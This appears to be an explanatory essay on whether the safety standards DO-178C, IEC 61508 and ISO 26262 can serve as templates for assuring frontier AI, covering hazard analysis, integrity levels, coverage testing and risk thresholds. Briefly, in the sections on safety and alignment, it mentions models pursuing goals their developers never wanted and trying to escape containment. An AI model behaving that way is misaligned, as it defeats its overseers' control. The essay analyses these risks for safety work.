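# DO-178C, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 as Templates for AI Assurance

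## What the three standards require

Aviation authorities use DO-178C to judge the software in civil aircraft. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in industrial plants, such as the controls that close a valve before a vessel bursts, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. All three require more rigorous engineering when the possible harm is more severe. Engineers and AI researchers disagree about whether that practice can carry over to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which developers build into many products. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, the leading advocate of carrying it over, does not propose applying the code-level rules unchanged, so it matters which rules concern code and which concern the system around it.

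*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) uses "safety" in the engineering sense of preventing a system from having harmful effects on its environment. A hazard is a condition that can lead a system to cause harm. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity, and a risk threshold is the level of risk above which someone must act before the system goes into use.

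### From hazard to approval in eight steps

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reduces the traditional engineering of critical systems to eight steps, using an autopilot as the example.

1. Describe the environment: the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and the ways they fail, the crew.
2. State the system requirements, meaning the effects the system must have on that environment, such as holding altitude within some range.
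3. Carry out a hazard analysis, a systematic search for circumstances that could lead to harm. An uncommanded pitch down is one.
4. Write safety requirements, which set acceptable failure rates and may rule out any design in which a single fault causes a catastrophe.
5. Validate the requirements by checking that they remove or mitigate every hazard.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it and verify that the specification and the finished product satisfy the safety requirements.
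8. Assemble the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment.

Engineers repeat the steps when a safeguard introduces a new hazard. For example, a suppression system added to control fire in an electronics bay can itself fail, and engineers must analyse that hazard before they go on. Verification also depends on someone understanding how the implementation works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider seldom feasible for learned behaviour.

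The assurance level links the early steps to the later ones. It sets how rigorous development and checking must be, based on the harm a failure could cause. DO-178C calls it the software level, though engineers usually say design assurance level (DAL). IEC 61508 calls it a safety integrity level (SIL), and ISO 26262 an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 include the hazard analysis that determines the level. DO-178C leaves that analysis to a separate aircraft safety assessment, which provides the software team's requirements and level.

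### DO-178C: objectives, tracing and coverage

DO-178C assigns software to one of five levels according to the worst effect that its failure could have on the aircraft. Each level has a number of objectives that the developer must show have been met. For some objectives, someone other than the item's author must do the checking.

| Level | Worst effect of failure | Objectives | With independent check |
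|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, with possible serious or fatal injuries | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, a significant loss of safety margin | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Published counts of the independent checks vary. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, a guide from a vendor of testing tools, gives 33, 21, 8 and 5 for levels A to D, three more at each level than the other counts of 30, 18, 5 and 2. DO-178C has three objectives for liaison with the certification authority at every level, which probably explains the difference.

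DO-178C's objectives increase unevenly from level D to level A. In *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument that the standard leaves implicit. At level D, the developer shows that the software's high-level requirements follow from the system's requirements and that the finished program meets them. Level C adds checks on the detailed requirements, architecture and source code that lie between the high-level requirements and the program. From level C to level A, the number of objectives rises only slightly, while the number of independent checks increases from 5 to 30. Holloway and Graydon conclude that every difference between levels B and A concerns confidence in the result.

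Tracing links the pieces of evidence. Each system requirement that software will fulfil must trace down to high-level requirements, then to low-level requirements and source code, and all code must trace back up. Test cases trace to requirements in the same way. Engineers can then find requirements that were never implemented and code that no requirement calls for.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code those requirement-based tests have exercised. Level C calls for statement coverage, in which the tests run every statement at least once. Level B adds decision coverage, in which every decision comes out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues,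 2001) explains MC/DC.

Take software that permits reverse thrust only if the wheels carry weight and the pilot has pulled the lever. Three tests suffice:

| Test | Weight on wheels | Lever pulled | Reverse thrust permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the weight on the wheels, and they have different outcomes. Tests 1 and 3 differ only in the lever, and their outcomes also differ. If the programmer typed "or" where the requirement has "and", the faulty program would still pass one test in which both conditions hold and one in which neither does, and those two tests are enough for full decision coverage. It would fail tests 2 and 3. Test 3 represents a landed aircraft whose pilot has not touched the lever.

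MC/DC saves more tests as the number of conditions grows. Testing every combination of *N* conditions takes 2^*N* tests, while MC/DC can need as few as *N* + 1. For ten conditions, that can mean 11 tests instead of 1,024. *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases* (2025) describes the criterion as a practical compromise for this reason.

Anyone adapting these objectives to another technology will want to know what each is for, but Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C rarely gives reasons. Members of the committee that wrote it broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary. They agreed much less about why, and even less about why a given objective applies at a given level.

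### IEC 61508: a target for each safety function

IEC 61508 starts from the gap between the risk without protection and the tolerable risk. Suppose an unprotected vessel would burst once in 10 years, and the tolerable rate is once in 5,000 years. A safety function, here an automatic shutdown, must then cut the risk by a factor of 500, so it may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed. That fraction, 0.002, is its maximum probability of failure on demand, and it falls in SIL 2.

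| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The demand figures come from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), and the hourly figures come from Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets the boundary between the two measures at one demand a year.

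For hardware, engineers can calculate whether a design meets its target. The 61508 Association works through a shutdown system with three pressure transmitters, a logic unit and two valves, either of which can close the line. Each valve assembly has about 2.1 dangerous undetected failures per million hours. If staff test it once a year, such a failure lasts half a year, or 4,380 hours, on average, so a single valve's probability of failure on demand is roughly 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 4,380, or 0.009. For the pair, the probability is 0.00105. It would be lower if the valves were independent, but the calculation assumes that one dangerous failure in ten disables both at once. These shared failures account for about nine tenths of the pair's probability of failure. The whole system's probability is 0.00129, which is a risk reduction factor of 777. Allowing for tests that miss some faults, and for more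 shared failures among the transmitters, lowers the factor to 295. Both results lie in SIL 2.

### Random and systematic failure

The valve calculation works because valves wear out and break at rates that can be estimated from past valves. Engineers call this random failure. Software does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic, meaning that they come from errors in the design or specification. An error does no harm until an input triggers it, and then every copy of the program fails in the same way, so a second computer running the same program offers no protection against it.

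HSE lists reliable hardware, redundancy, fault detection and regular testing as defences against random failure. Its defences against systematic failure are a properly managed life cycle, from hazard analysis to modification, as well as independence and diversity. Diversity means building a second version separately and comparing the results. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that this improves reliability, but warn that nobody can assume the two versions fail independently, which makes the benefit very hard to quantify.

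Engineers can check modest reliability targets by running the software and counting its failures, but this is impractical for very strict ones. The figure often quoted for aircraft is 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour, which is one failure in about 114,000 years of operation, before any allowance for statistical confidence. Hayhurst and colleagues add that the statistical quality assurance methods used for physical devices do not apply to software, and that conclusions about software quality are hazardous unless someone has tested every possible input.

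The standards grade software by the rigour of the process that produced it. Under IEC 61508, the SIL assigned to software determines which development methods and life-cycle measures apply. DO-178C attaches no failure probability to a software level. The 10⁻⁹ figure applies to aircraft functions whose failure would be catastrophic, but Rapita Systems' table lists failure rates beside the software levels, so readers may mistake them for properties of the code. The inference that a more rigorous process produces more reliable software rests on engineering judgment and experience in service.

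### ISO 26262: severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 derives its grade from three ratings of a hazardous event. Severity runs from 0 to 3, and 3 covers deaths and injuries the victim may not survive. Exposure runs from 0 to 4 and rates the share of its operating time that a car spends in the situation where the fault would matter. A 4 means more than 10%, a 3 means between 1% and 10%, and a 2 means less than 1%. Controllability runs from 0 to 3, and 3 means fewer than nine in ten drivers or other people involved could avoid the harm.

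The standard gives the result as a lookup table, but when all the ratings are above zero, adding them gives the same result. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest grade; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Ordinary quality management is enough for totals below 7.

Suppose a car's steering turns the wheels by itself at motorway speed. The car may cross into other traffic, so severity is 3. Many drivers spend more than a tenth of their time at such speeds, so exposure is 4. Few could correct the swerve in time, so controllability is 3. The total is 10, and the steering function needs ASIL D. If the same fault could arise only in a mode that accounts for less than 1% of operating time, such as towing a trailer, the crash would be just as deadly and just as hard to avoid, but exposure would drop to 2, the total to 8 and the grade to ASIL B.

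Exposure describes how common the driving situation is, not how likely the fault is, so the scheme needs no failure rate for software. An analyst can still lower the grade by dividing driving into situations so narrow that each looks rare, and ISO 26262 warns against this.

Engineers then assign the ASIL to a safety goal and derive detailed requirements from that goal. A study for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, applied this part of ISO 26262 to a generic steer-by-wire system, in which electronics carry the driver's commands to the wheels. The study combined three hazard analysis methods and produced five safety goals for the vehicle and 81 functional safety requirements.

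### What the authorities approve

The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers. It examines software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft, during type certification, which approves a design before the manufacturer sells aircraft built to it. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that hazards lie in the environment, so a program considered on its own has none to assess. Holloway and Graydon also see wisdom in this practice, because whether an argument for a piece of software is adequate depends on the details of the project.

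EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* accepts DO-178C as a means of compliance in Europe. An applicant who chooses it should satisfy all the objectives for the assigned level. DO-178C is not law, however, and both EASA and the FAA allow other means of compliance.

Outside aviation, the approver has less control. Test bodies certify industrial components to a SIL, but HSE points out that a certificate does not remove the need to confirm that the complete safety function meets its target. IEC 61508 requires a more independent assessor as the SIL rises, and at SIL 4 the assessor must come from a separate organisation. Under ISO 26262, the assessor of an ASIL D system must be independent of the department that developed it but may work for the same company. American carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety rules.

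### The accident record

Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure of verification, the seventh of their steps. The industry verifies software mostly through code review, static analysis (automated inspection of code without running it) and testing, with very little mathematical proof. These methods are elementary, slow and expensive, but the industry knows how to use them. The accident record cannot establish which of them prevented accidents, because airliners also have redundant hardware and trained crews.

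Bloomfield and Rushby trace failures of modern aircraft to the validation of requirements, and often further back to the hazard analysis or the institutions responsible for it. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft's angle to the airflow was too steep, and it relied on one such sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died. The software did what its requirements specified, but nobody had dealt properly with the likelihood and consequences of a fault in a single sensor.

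Even full MC/DC would not have caught that error, because coverage compares code with requirements and takes the requirements as given. Holloway and Graydon make the same point about DO-178C as a whole, noting that a software team that receives bad requirements and follows the standard may well implement them correctly. They add that DO-178C alone would poorly serve any community whose software developers write their own requirements.

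## The case for adapting them to AI

Holloway and Graydon's warning about developers who write their own requirements closely fits frontier AI. Özcan writes in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that governments and third parties inspect other high-risk sectors at the start and keep inspecting them, while AI developers mostly govern themselves and make voluntary commitments. Khlaaf argued in a September 2026 *Nature* article, summarised in the AI Now Institute's *Related Press*, that AI companies should face the independent oversight and penalties that aviation and banking already face. Inspectors need criteria to inspect against, and most of Khlaaf's technical work is about supplying them.

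### A hazard analysis for code-writing models

In 2022 Khlaaf and four OpenAI co-authors published *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, which covers models such as Codex that wrote code from instructions in ordinary English. The framework starts from MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard. Engineers who follow the standard list the hazards of a whole system, rate each for severity and frequency, remove those they can and reduce the rest.

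The military scale of severity covers death, injury, environmental damage and financial loss. A language model can also do harm of other kinds, so the co-authors wrote new severity categories. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, reused them for general-purpose models. In shortened form they are:

| Category | Harm to people |
|---|---|
| 1, catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability or other direct harm |
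| 2, critical | Manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination that may lead to mental or physical harm; serious errors affecting many people |
| 3, major | Injury, or serious errors affecting a few people |
| 4, minor | Injury or error with no long-term harm |

Frequency runs from A (frequent) through B (probable), C (occasional) and D (remote) to E (improbable). A hazard rated 1A is the worst, and one rated 4E is the mildest.

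By 2023 Khlaaf was writing for Trail of Bits, a software security company, and thought the earlier method was incomplete. Its sources of hazards, such as "application" and "system design", were too broad to help an analyst identify particular hazards. It was also unclear how to apply the method to a model with many uses.

### Safety and alignment

Khlaaf believes that AI developers have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering and changed its meaning. Value alignment means designing an AI system so that its goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf considers this a kind of system requirement, a statement of what people want the system to do. Safety engineers must also prevent harm caused by systems that meet their requirements, such as the 737 MAX's software. A developer who equates alignment with safety can call a system safe because it does what its makers intended.

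Khlaaf argues that even a well-meant specification does not reveal the hazards nobody thought of, so somebody must still look for them. This is her answer to an objection an alignment researcher could raise, that a fully aligned system would be safe by definition because human values include not hurting people. Her definition of safety also covers failures that occur when a system tries to meet its intent, so it includes a model that pursues goals its developers never wanted. The two camps therefore differ less than their terminology suggests, and their disagreement is about evidence. For Khlaaf, a test in which a model behaves as intended proves little until someone has worked out what could go wrong where people will use it.

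Khlaaf interprets recent incidents the same way. On Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, in August 2026, she attributed cyberattacks by AI models to companies that had trained and assigned the models to attack and then ran them in insecure environments. The AI Now Institute also quotes her view that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped the OpenAI hack well before it reached Hugging Face's data. Such engineering limits the damage whatever the model's aims, so there is good reason to examine the system first. Those aims still belong in the hazard analysis, because they affect how hard the model will try to escape containment.

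### Methods that do not carry over

Khlaaf also rejects some of the techniques that AI researchers have taken from safety engineering. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component can break and trace the effects. In fault tree analysis, they work backwards from an accident to the component failures that could combine to cause it. Both suit hardware such as shutdown valves. But a model's failures are systematic, and many emerge only from the behaviour of the whole system, so an analyst who finds no fault in any single part may still miss the harm.

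Cybersecurity methods protect a system from hostile surroundings, whereas safety engineers try to stop the system from harming what is around it. Red teaming, for example, means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds. AI developers use the term for probing a model until it produces something harmful and then updating the model. Khlaaf would call that stress testing, which can reveal unknown failures but does not measure readiness for an attack.

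By 2025, however, Khlaaf and West listed FMEA and fault trees among the established activities that they said AI developers were wrong to replace with red teaming. The two positions are compatible only if component methods support a wider analysis of the system, which is the role Khlaaf had given FMEA in 2023.

### Defining the conditions of use

An operational design domain states the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. The idea comes from automated driving, where a car may be fit for a motorway in clear weather but not for city streets or snow. Khlaaf's central proposal is to define one for each intended use of a general-purpose model and assess the risks of that use separately. Without such limits, she argues, a model has too many applications for anyone to evaluate its safety. Aviation authorities do not certify a generic vehicle, and Khlaaf sees no need to assess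 a model for every conceivable task before assessing it for one.

Her version has five categories:

- the application, such as health or law;
- the users and agents, including people whose data trained the model;
- the vector, meaning the part of the system through which harm can arise;
- protected characteristics, such as race or disability;
- the assets at stake.

Analysts must consider every category, and how the categories interact, even where they see no risk.

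Khlaaf's worked example is a neural network that looks for skin cancer.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source of hazard | System design: model training |
| Hazard | The training data do not properly represent some groups |
| Trigger | Someone uses the classifier on non-white skin |
| Application | Human health |
| Users and agents | End user |
| Vector | Training data |
| Protected characteristic | Race |
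| Asset | Data |
| Possible effect | The classifier misses a cancer or calls it benign |
| Risk index | 2B |

The index means the hazard is critical and probable. No component has broken, so a search for broken parts would find nothing. The developer can use the entries under "vector" and "protected characteristic" to see where the fault lies and how to divide the test cases. A single accuracy figure for all patients could hide the problem if most of them were white.

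Khlaaf leaves the mitigation and the index after mitigation blank in this row, but she explains that analysts recalculate the index after each set of changes and repeat the process until no undesirable risk remains. If the developer retrained the classifier on all skin tones, and tests then showed that it seldom missed a cancer on dark skin, the frequency might fall from B to D. A missed cancer would do as much harm as before, so the severity would stay at 2 and the new index would be 2D. A clinic could also lower the risk by narrowing the operational design domain to patients like those in the training data, but other patients would then go without the tool.

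Both the severity and the likelihood in the 2B rating are open to question. Khlaaf's scale puts death in category 1, and a missed skin cancer can kill, so another analyst might have chosen 1B. Khlaaf gives no error rate or number of patients to support the B. The example shows how to record a risk, but she places estimating likelihood outside the paper's scope and says it needs new techniques from fields ranging from machine learning to social science.

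The procedure could also be slow. Taking one main entry from each category except the application gives 6,384 combinations for a single use. Analysts could dismiss most of them quickly, but a developer whose model goes into thousands of products could hardly repeat the procedure for each, so much of the work would fall to the companies that build those products. Khlaaf partly allows for this, since she designed the method for outside users as well as developers.

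### What Khlaaf concedes

Khlaaf accepts that tolerable risk is hard to determine for a learned system. A model can fail in new ways, its failures can differ from one run to the next, and some of them are ethical. She also accepts that static analysis, formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) and comprehensive testing do not transfer to models. In 2023, researchers had yet to develop equivalents or were still working on them. A model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn, so a developer could apply every technique in IEC 61508 and still not know how the model will behave.

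The code-level rules still apply, but only to the ordinary software around the model, where errors can spread. Khlaaf cites research on a case in which an invalid numerical value in the code caused uncontrolled acceleration. For the model itself, she would extend the idea of a rigorous process to cover where the data comes from and how it is handled. She adds that such a process helps reduce risks but is not meant to identify them, so the hazard analysis has to come first.

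These concessions weaken the link between hazard and rigour that the three standards rely on. A regulator could assign a SIL to a function performed by a model, but the developer would have no accepted way to show that the model met it. The regulator could still refuse approval. Khlaaf seems ready for that outcome, since her interview with Weihe reaches the conclusion stated in its title, *AI algorithms are unsuitable for safety-critical applications*.

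### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Deciding whether a risk is acceptable requires a risk threshold, which a risk index does not provide. Khlaaf and West argue that this threshold should come from public deliberation, not from AI developers. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr distinguished measuring a risk, which is a scientific task, from accepting it, which depends on public values. He held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with the measurement.

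Values affect even how harm is counted. Starr compared one person disabled for a year with 365 people disabled for a day each. The total number of lost days is the same, but the single long disability has the higher social cost on what Starr called an individual scale. An analyst who adds up the days has chosen a different scale. Starr thought that democracies mixed individual and societal scales, while autocracies and military organisations gave too much weight to the societal one.

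In 1981 Starr proposed an upper bound on the risk from nuclear power of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year among a million people, which Starr equated with the routine risks people normally accept. The lower design target was 10⁻⁸. Khlaaf and West quote this as 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 per million. The 0.01 figure also fits Starr's description of the target as about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards, if that risk is around one in a million a year.

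The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later chose a level between Starr's two figures. Under its 1986 safety goals, an average person's risk of prompt death from an accident at a nearby reactor should not exceed a thousandth of their risk of prompt death from all other accidents. That is roughly 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or 0.5 deaths per million people.

Starr's principles support Khlaaf and West better than Starr's numbers do. The upper bound came from risks that people already put up with, which is not the same as a public decision to accept them. Starr was also a technologist proposing a threshold, although a public body had the final say. Khlaaf and West suggest no figure for AI. They want new bodies that bring together civil society, legislatures and the judiciary, and they warn that setting such thresholds can take years or decades. They also reject average human performance as a stopgap. AI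 fails in different and less predictable ways than people do, so a model with the same error rate as a person could still do more harm.

### Starting with poor data

Nuclear engineers faced a similar shortage of evidence. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. No commercial reactor of the type it covered had ever had a meltdown, so Rasmussen's team had no accident rate to use. They used event trees and fault trees to break possible accidents into smaller failures, such as a pump not starting, for which some data existed. They then combined the probabilities of these failures to estimate that a core melt would occur about once in 20,000 years of reactor operation.

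In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the study's general method but found that it had greatly understated its uncertainties. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not consider the study's overall risk estimate reliable. Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant, operators misread the situation and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had identified small losses of coolant and human error as important contributors to risk, while regulators were concentrating on large pipe breaks. Interest in the method revived, and in 1995 the Commission adopted a policy of using it more widely.

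WASH-1400 is a good precedent for starting a hazard analysis before the data are adequate, since its account of how accidents happen proved more useful than its overall risk estimate. It is a weaker precedent for quantifying AI risk, because it calculated that estimate from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, and a learned model has no such parts.

### Accuracy and failure on demand

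Khlaaf often relies on accuracy figures in interviews. On Amanpour and Company's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), she said that Maven, a targeting system the US military uses in Iran, had accuracy as low as 30% in some situations. She added that the average for such models could be as low as 50%, which she likened to flipping a coin. She later told Democracy Now! that accuracy and reliability ranged from 30 to 60%. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 99.99% that Khlaaf and West associate with the highest SILs, because they measure different things.

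Accuracy is the share of all cases that a model gets right, whereas probability of failure on demand is measured only over the cases in which a safety function is needed. If 100 of 10,000 camera images from a factory show a person in the path of a machine, a detector that never raises the alarm is right about the other 9,900. It is therefore 99% accurate, but it fails on every demand. A detector that always raises the alarm is only 1% accurate and never fails on demand, but the factory could not operate with it.

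An average can also hide the cases that matter most. According to the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, machine-learning researchers have generally focused on average accuracy, while people who work on safety-critical systems worry about the worst case. The coin comparison is also flawed, because 50% accuracy equals chance only when there are two equally likely answers. A model that correctly identifies a vehicle's type half the time, out of a hundred possible types, does far better than chance but may still be unfit to help choose targets.

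A SIL applies to a safety function, not to a system that recommends targets. Such a system creates a hazard, and the person who reviews its recommendations is the safeguard. The figure comparable to a SIL would be the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers let through. If half the recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch 99% of the errors, one recommendation in 200 is wrong and gets past them. If they catch only half the errors, one in four does.

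Khlaaf's evidence about the reviewers therefore matters more than the accuracy figures. She told Amanpour and Company that decades of research have documented automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation without checking it. She said the military hopes to select 1,000 targets an hour with Maven and claims that a cell of 20 people can do work that once took 2,000. If those 20 divided the targets equally, each would have 72 seconds per target. A safety engineer would want to know how often reviewers miss errors at that pace.

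Low accuracy still matters, because it determines how often the safeguard has to work. Khlaaf also described an Air Force targeting model whose users thought it was 90% accurate, when it achieved only 25% in practice. A drop like that is a strong argument for testing a model in its operational design domain. In the AI Now Institute's *Why Human Control Isn't Enough in Military AI with Heidy Khlaaf*, she distinguishes accuracy, a narrow measure, from real-world performance. The notes to Computer Says Maybe's *Computer Says Kill*, a podcast episode in which she appears, call the industry's safety benchmarks meaningless at best. The same caution should apply to accuracy figures that favour her side.

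### Wider support for the comparison

People outside safety engineering have also compared AI with older high-risk industries, usually more loosely. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, urges AI companies to learn from the nuclear industry. The Singaporean minister Josephine Teo made a similar comparison in September 2026, as did David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, in *The Atlantic* the following month. Teo and Robinson refer to aviation or nuclear practice in general, and neither proposes DO-178C, IEC 61508 or ISO 26262 as a template. They lend political support to outside oversight but leave open whether the engineering behind it can work for a general-purpose model.

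## The case that they do not fit general-purpose models

Most critics object to applying the three standards directly but would keep the underlying approach. Some of the bluntest are safety engineers. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call aligning opaque models "an intractable problem" and think that efforts to make the AI itself trustworthy typically give little credible assurance. They still want developers to practise systems engineering and treat the model as an untrusted part of the system. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) are milder in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They treat established risk management as a useful foundation but point out that most AI standards built on it predate frontier AI and address systems with a narrow purpose.

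Bloomfield and Rushby give two reasons for the misfit. The first is that nobody knows in detail how a machine-learned model produces a given output, which makes it hard to specify how the system will work and to verify it, the sixth and seventh of their eight steps. The second is that the developer of a general-purpose model does not know where others will use it, which also makes the first five steps hard, from describing the environment to validating the safety requirements. A chatbot has both problems, while a skin cancer classifier has only the first.

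### No specification to trace to

DO-178C's rules on tracing and coverage assume that engineers write down what the software should do and then write code that does it. In the reverse-thrust example, three tests could show whether the code contained the "and" that the requirement called for. But a neural network's code consists of general instructions for multiplying and adding numbers. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training, so nearly the same code can run a network that recognises runways and one that translates French.

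Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, describe the consequences in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. A neural network's intended behaviour emerges from training, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so one test case can achieve 100% structural coverage. A developer could therefore report full coverage for a network that gets nearly every other input wrong.

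SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) assessed whether existing aerospace standards were compatible with machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that traditional development assurance was not enough on its own.

Engineers can still specify what a network must do even if they cannot specify its weights. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing power. The company gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its training process. The FAA agreed that this kind of evidence could show compliance under its existing process.

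However, the function was level D, so it was exempt from the checks on detailed requirements and source code that begin at level C, which a network cannot satisfy in the usual way. The older algorithm could also supply correct answers to compare with the network's. No such reference exists for an instruction like "help the user without causing harm". The Collins case is good evidence that a missing trace is tolerable when the task is well defined and the possible harm is minor. Aviation's new machine-learning standard is intended to go one level higher.

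### No fixed environment

Hazards lie in the environment, so a developer who does not know the environment cannot list them. Nuclear engineers have a similar problem, because a reactor could face endless combinations of events. They design for the worst credible event of each kind, such as the largest tsunami or the heaviest impact on the reactor building. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the same method might help with AI, but they expect it to be hard to find a set of events that covers enough. A plant that withstands the largest tsunami should withstand smaller ones, but requests to a chatbot cannot be ranked in this way.

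The boundary of the system is unclear. Ziosi and colleagues note that one company may both develop a model and sell services based on it, while other companies fine-tune it and build it into their own products. They find no standard way to list these dependencies or to say who is responsible where one company's work meets another's. Users vary too, because anyone can use a chatbot, whereas many critical systems have trained operators.

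Khlaaf proposes assessing one use at a time. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) think that a safety case can also cover open-ended use if it states who can access the model and how. They sketch a case for a model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the probability that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people below 10⁻⁷ a year. The developer argues that the model lacks the capabilities to cause such an event, citing capability tests, experts' views on the level at which capabilities become dangerous, and reports from outside red teams.

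Arguing that a model lacks a dangerous capability avoids the need to list every product that uses it. If a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, it cannot do so as a tutor or a travel agent either. But the argument covers only the catastrophes that someone chose to examine, and it does not address harms such as missed cancer diagnoses. Capability tests do not produce an annual probability, so getting from the evidence to 10⁻⁷ requires judgment. The argument also fails once a model gains the capability in question. Buhl and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of such systems.

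Bloomfield and Rushby similarly criticize the commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit for focusing on worst cases without explaining how those cases were chosen. They would instead take representative applications through all eight steps. That should reveal hazards that a generic argument misses, though nobody could be sure the sample was representative enough.

### What testing can show

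If engineers can neither read a model's weights nor list its hazards, they might hope to test it until they trust it. Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a clean run, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that would have made such a run only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

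Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

To support a claim of at most 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, testers need about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 in total if one fails. To support the aircraft figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour, they need 3 billion hours without a failure, which is roughly 342,000 years for one aircraft or 342 years for a fleet of 1,000 flying continuously.

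A chatbot's reliability is easier to test than a flight control system's. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculates the expected test time for a system whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, assuming each test takes a tenth of a second. Software that receives ten inputs a second, like a flight control system, would need 1.14 million years. Software that receives one input a day would need 1.32 years, because it has far fewer chances to fail during a mission. A chatbot answers separate requests, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once, so a million trials are feasible.

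Butler and Finelli add that someone must decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. Reading 30,000 answers at a minute each takes 500 hours. A second model could grade them faster, but if it detects only half the failures, 30,000 answers with no detected failures support a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁴ on the failure rate instead of 10⁻⁴, and they support no bound on a kind of failure that the grader never detects.

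The trials must also resemble real use. Suppose 1% of users ask about drug interactions, the model gets one in ten of those answers dangerously wrong, and the test set contains no such questions. The failure rate in use is then at least 10⁻³, ten times the bound that 30,000 failure-free trials appear to support. More trials from the same test set would lower the calculated bound but still miss these failures.

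Even a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per use might not be enough. At a billion uses a day, it would mean 100,000 failures a day. Some would be trivial, but only a hazard analysis can separate those from the rest.

Developers can repair failures as they find them, but the returns diminish. Butler and Finelli examined an earlier experiment in which one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. By extrapolation, the program would need 23 repairs to reach flight-control reliability, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. This problem is probably worse for language models. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the limits of corrective training to "huge numbers of individually rare defects".

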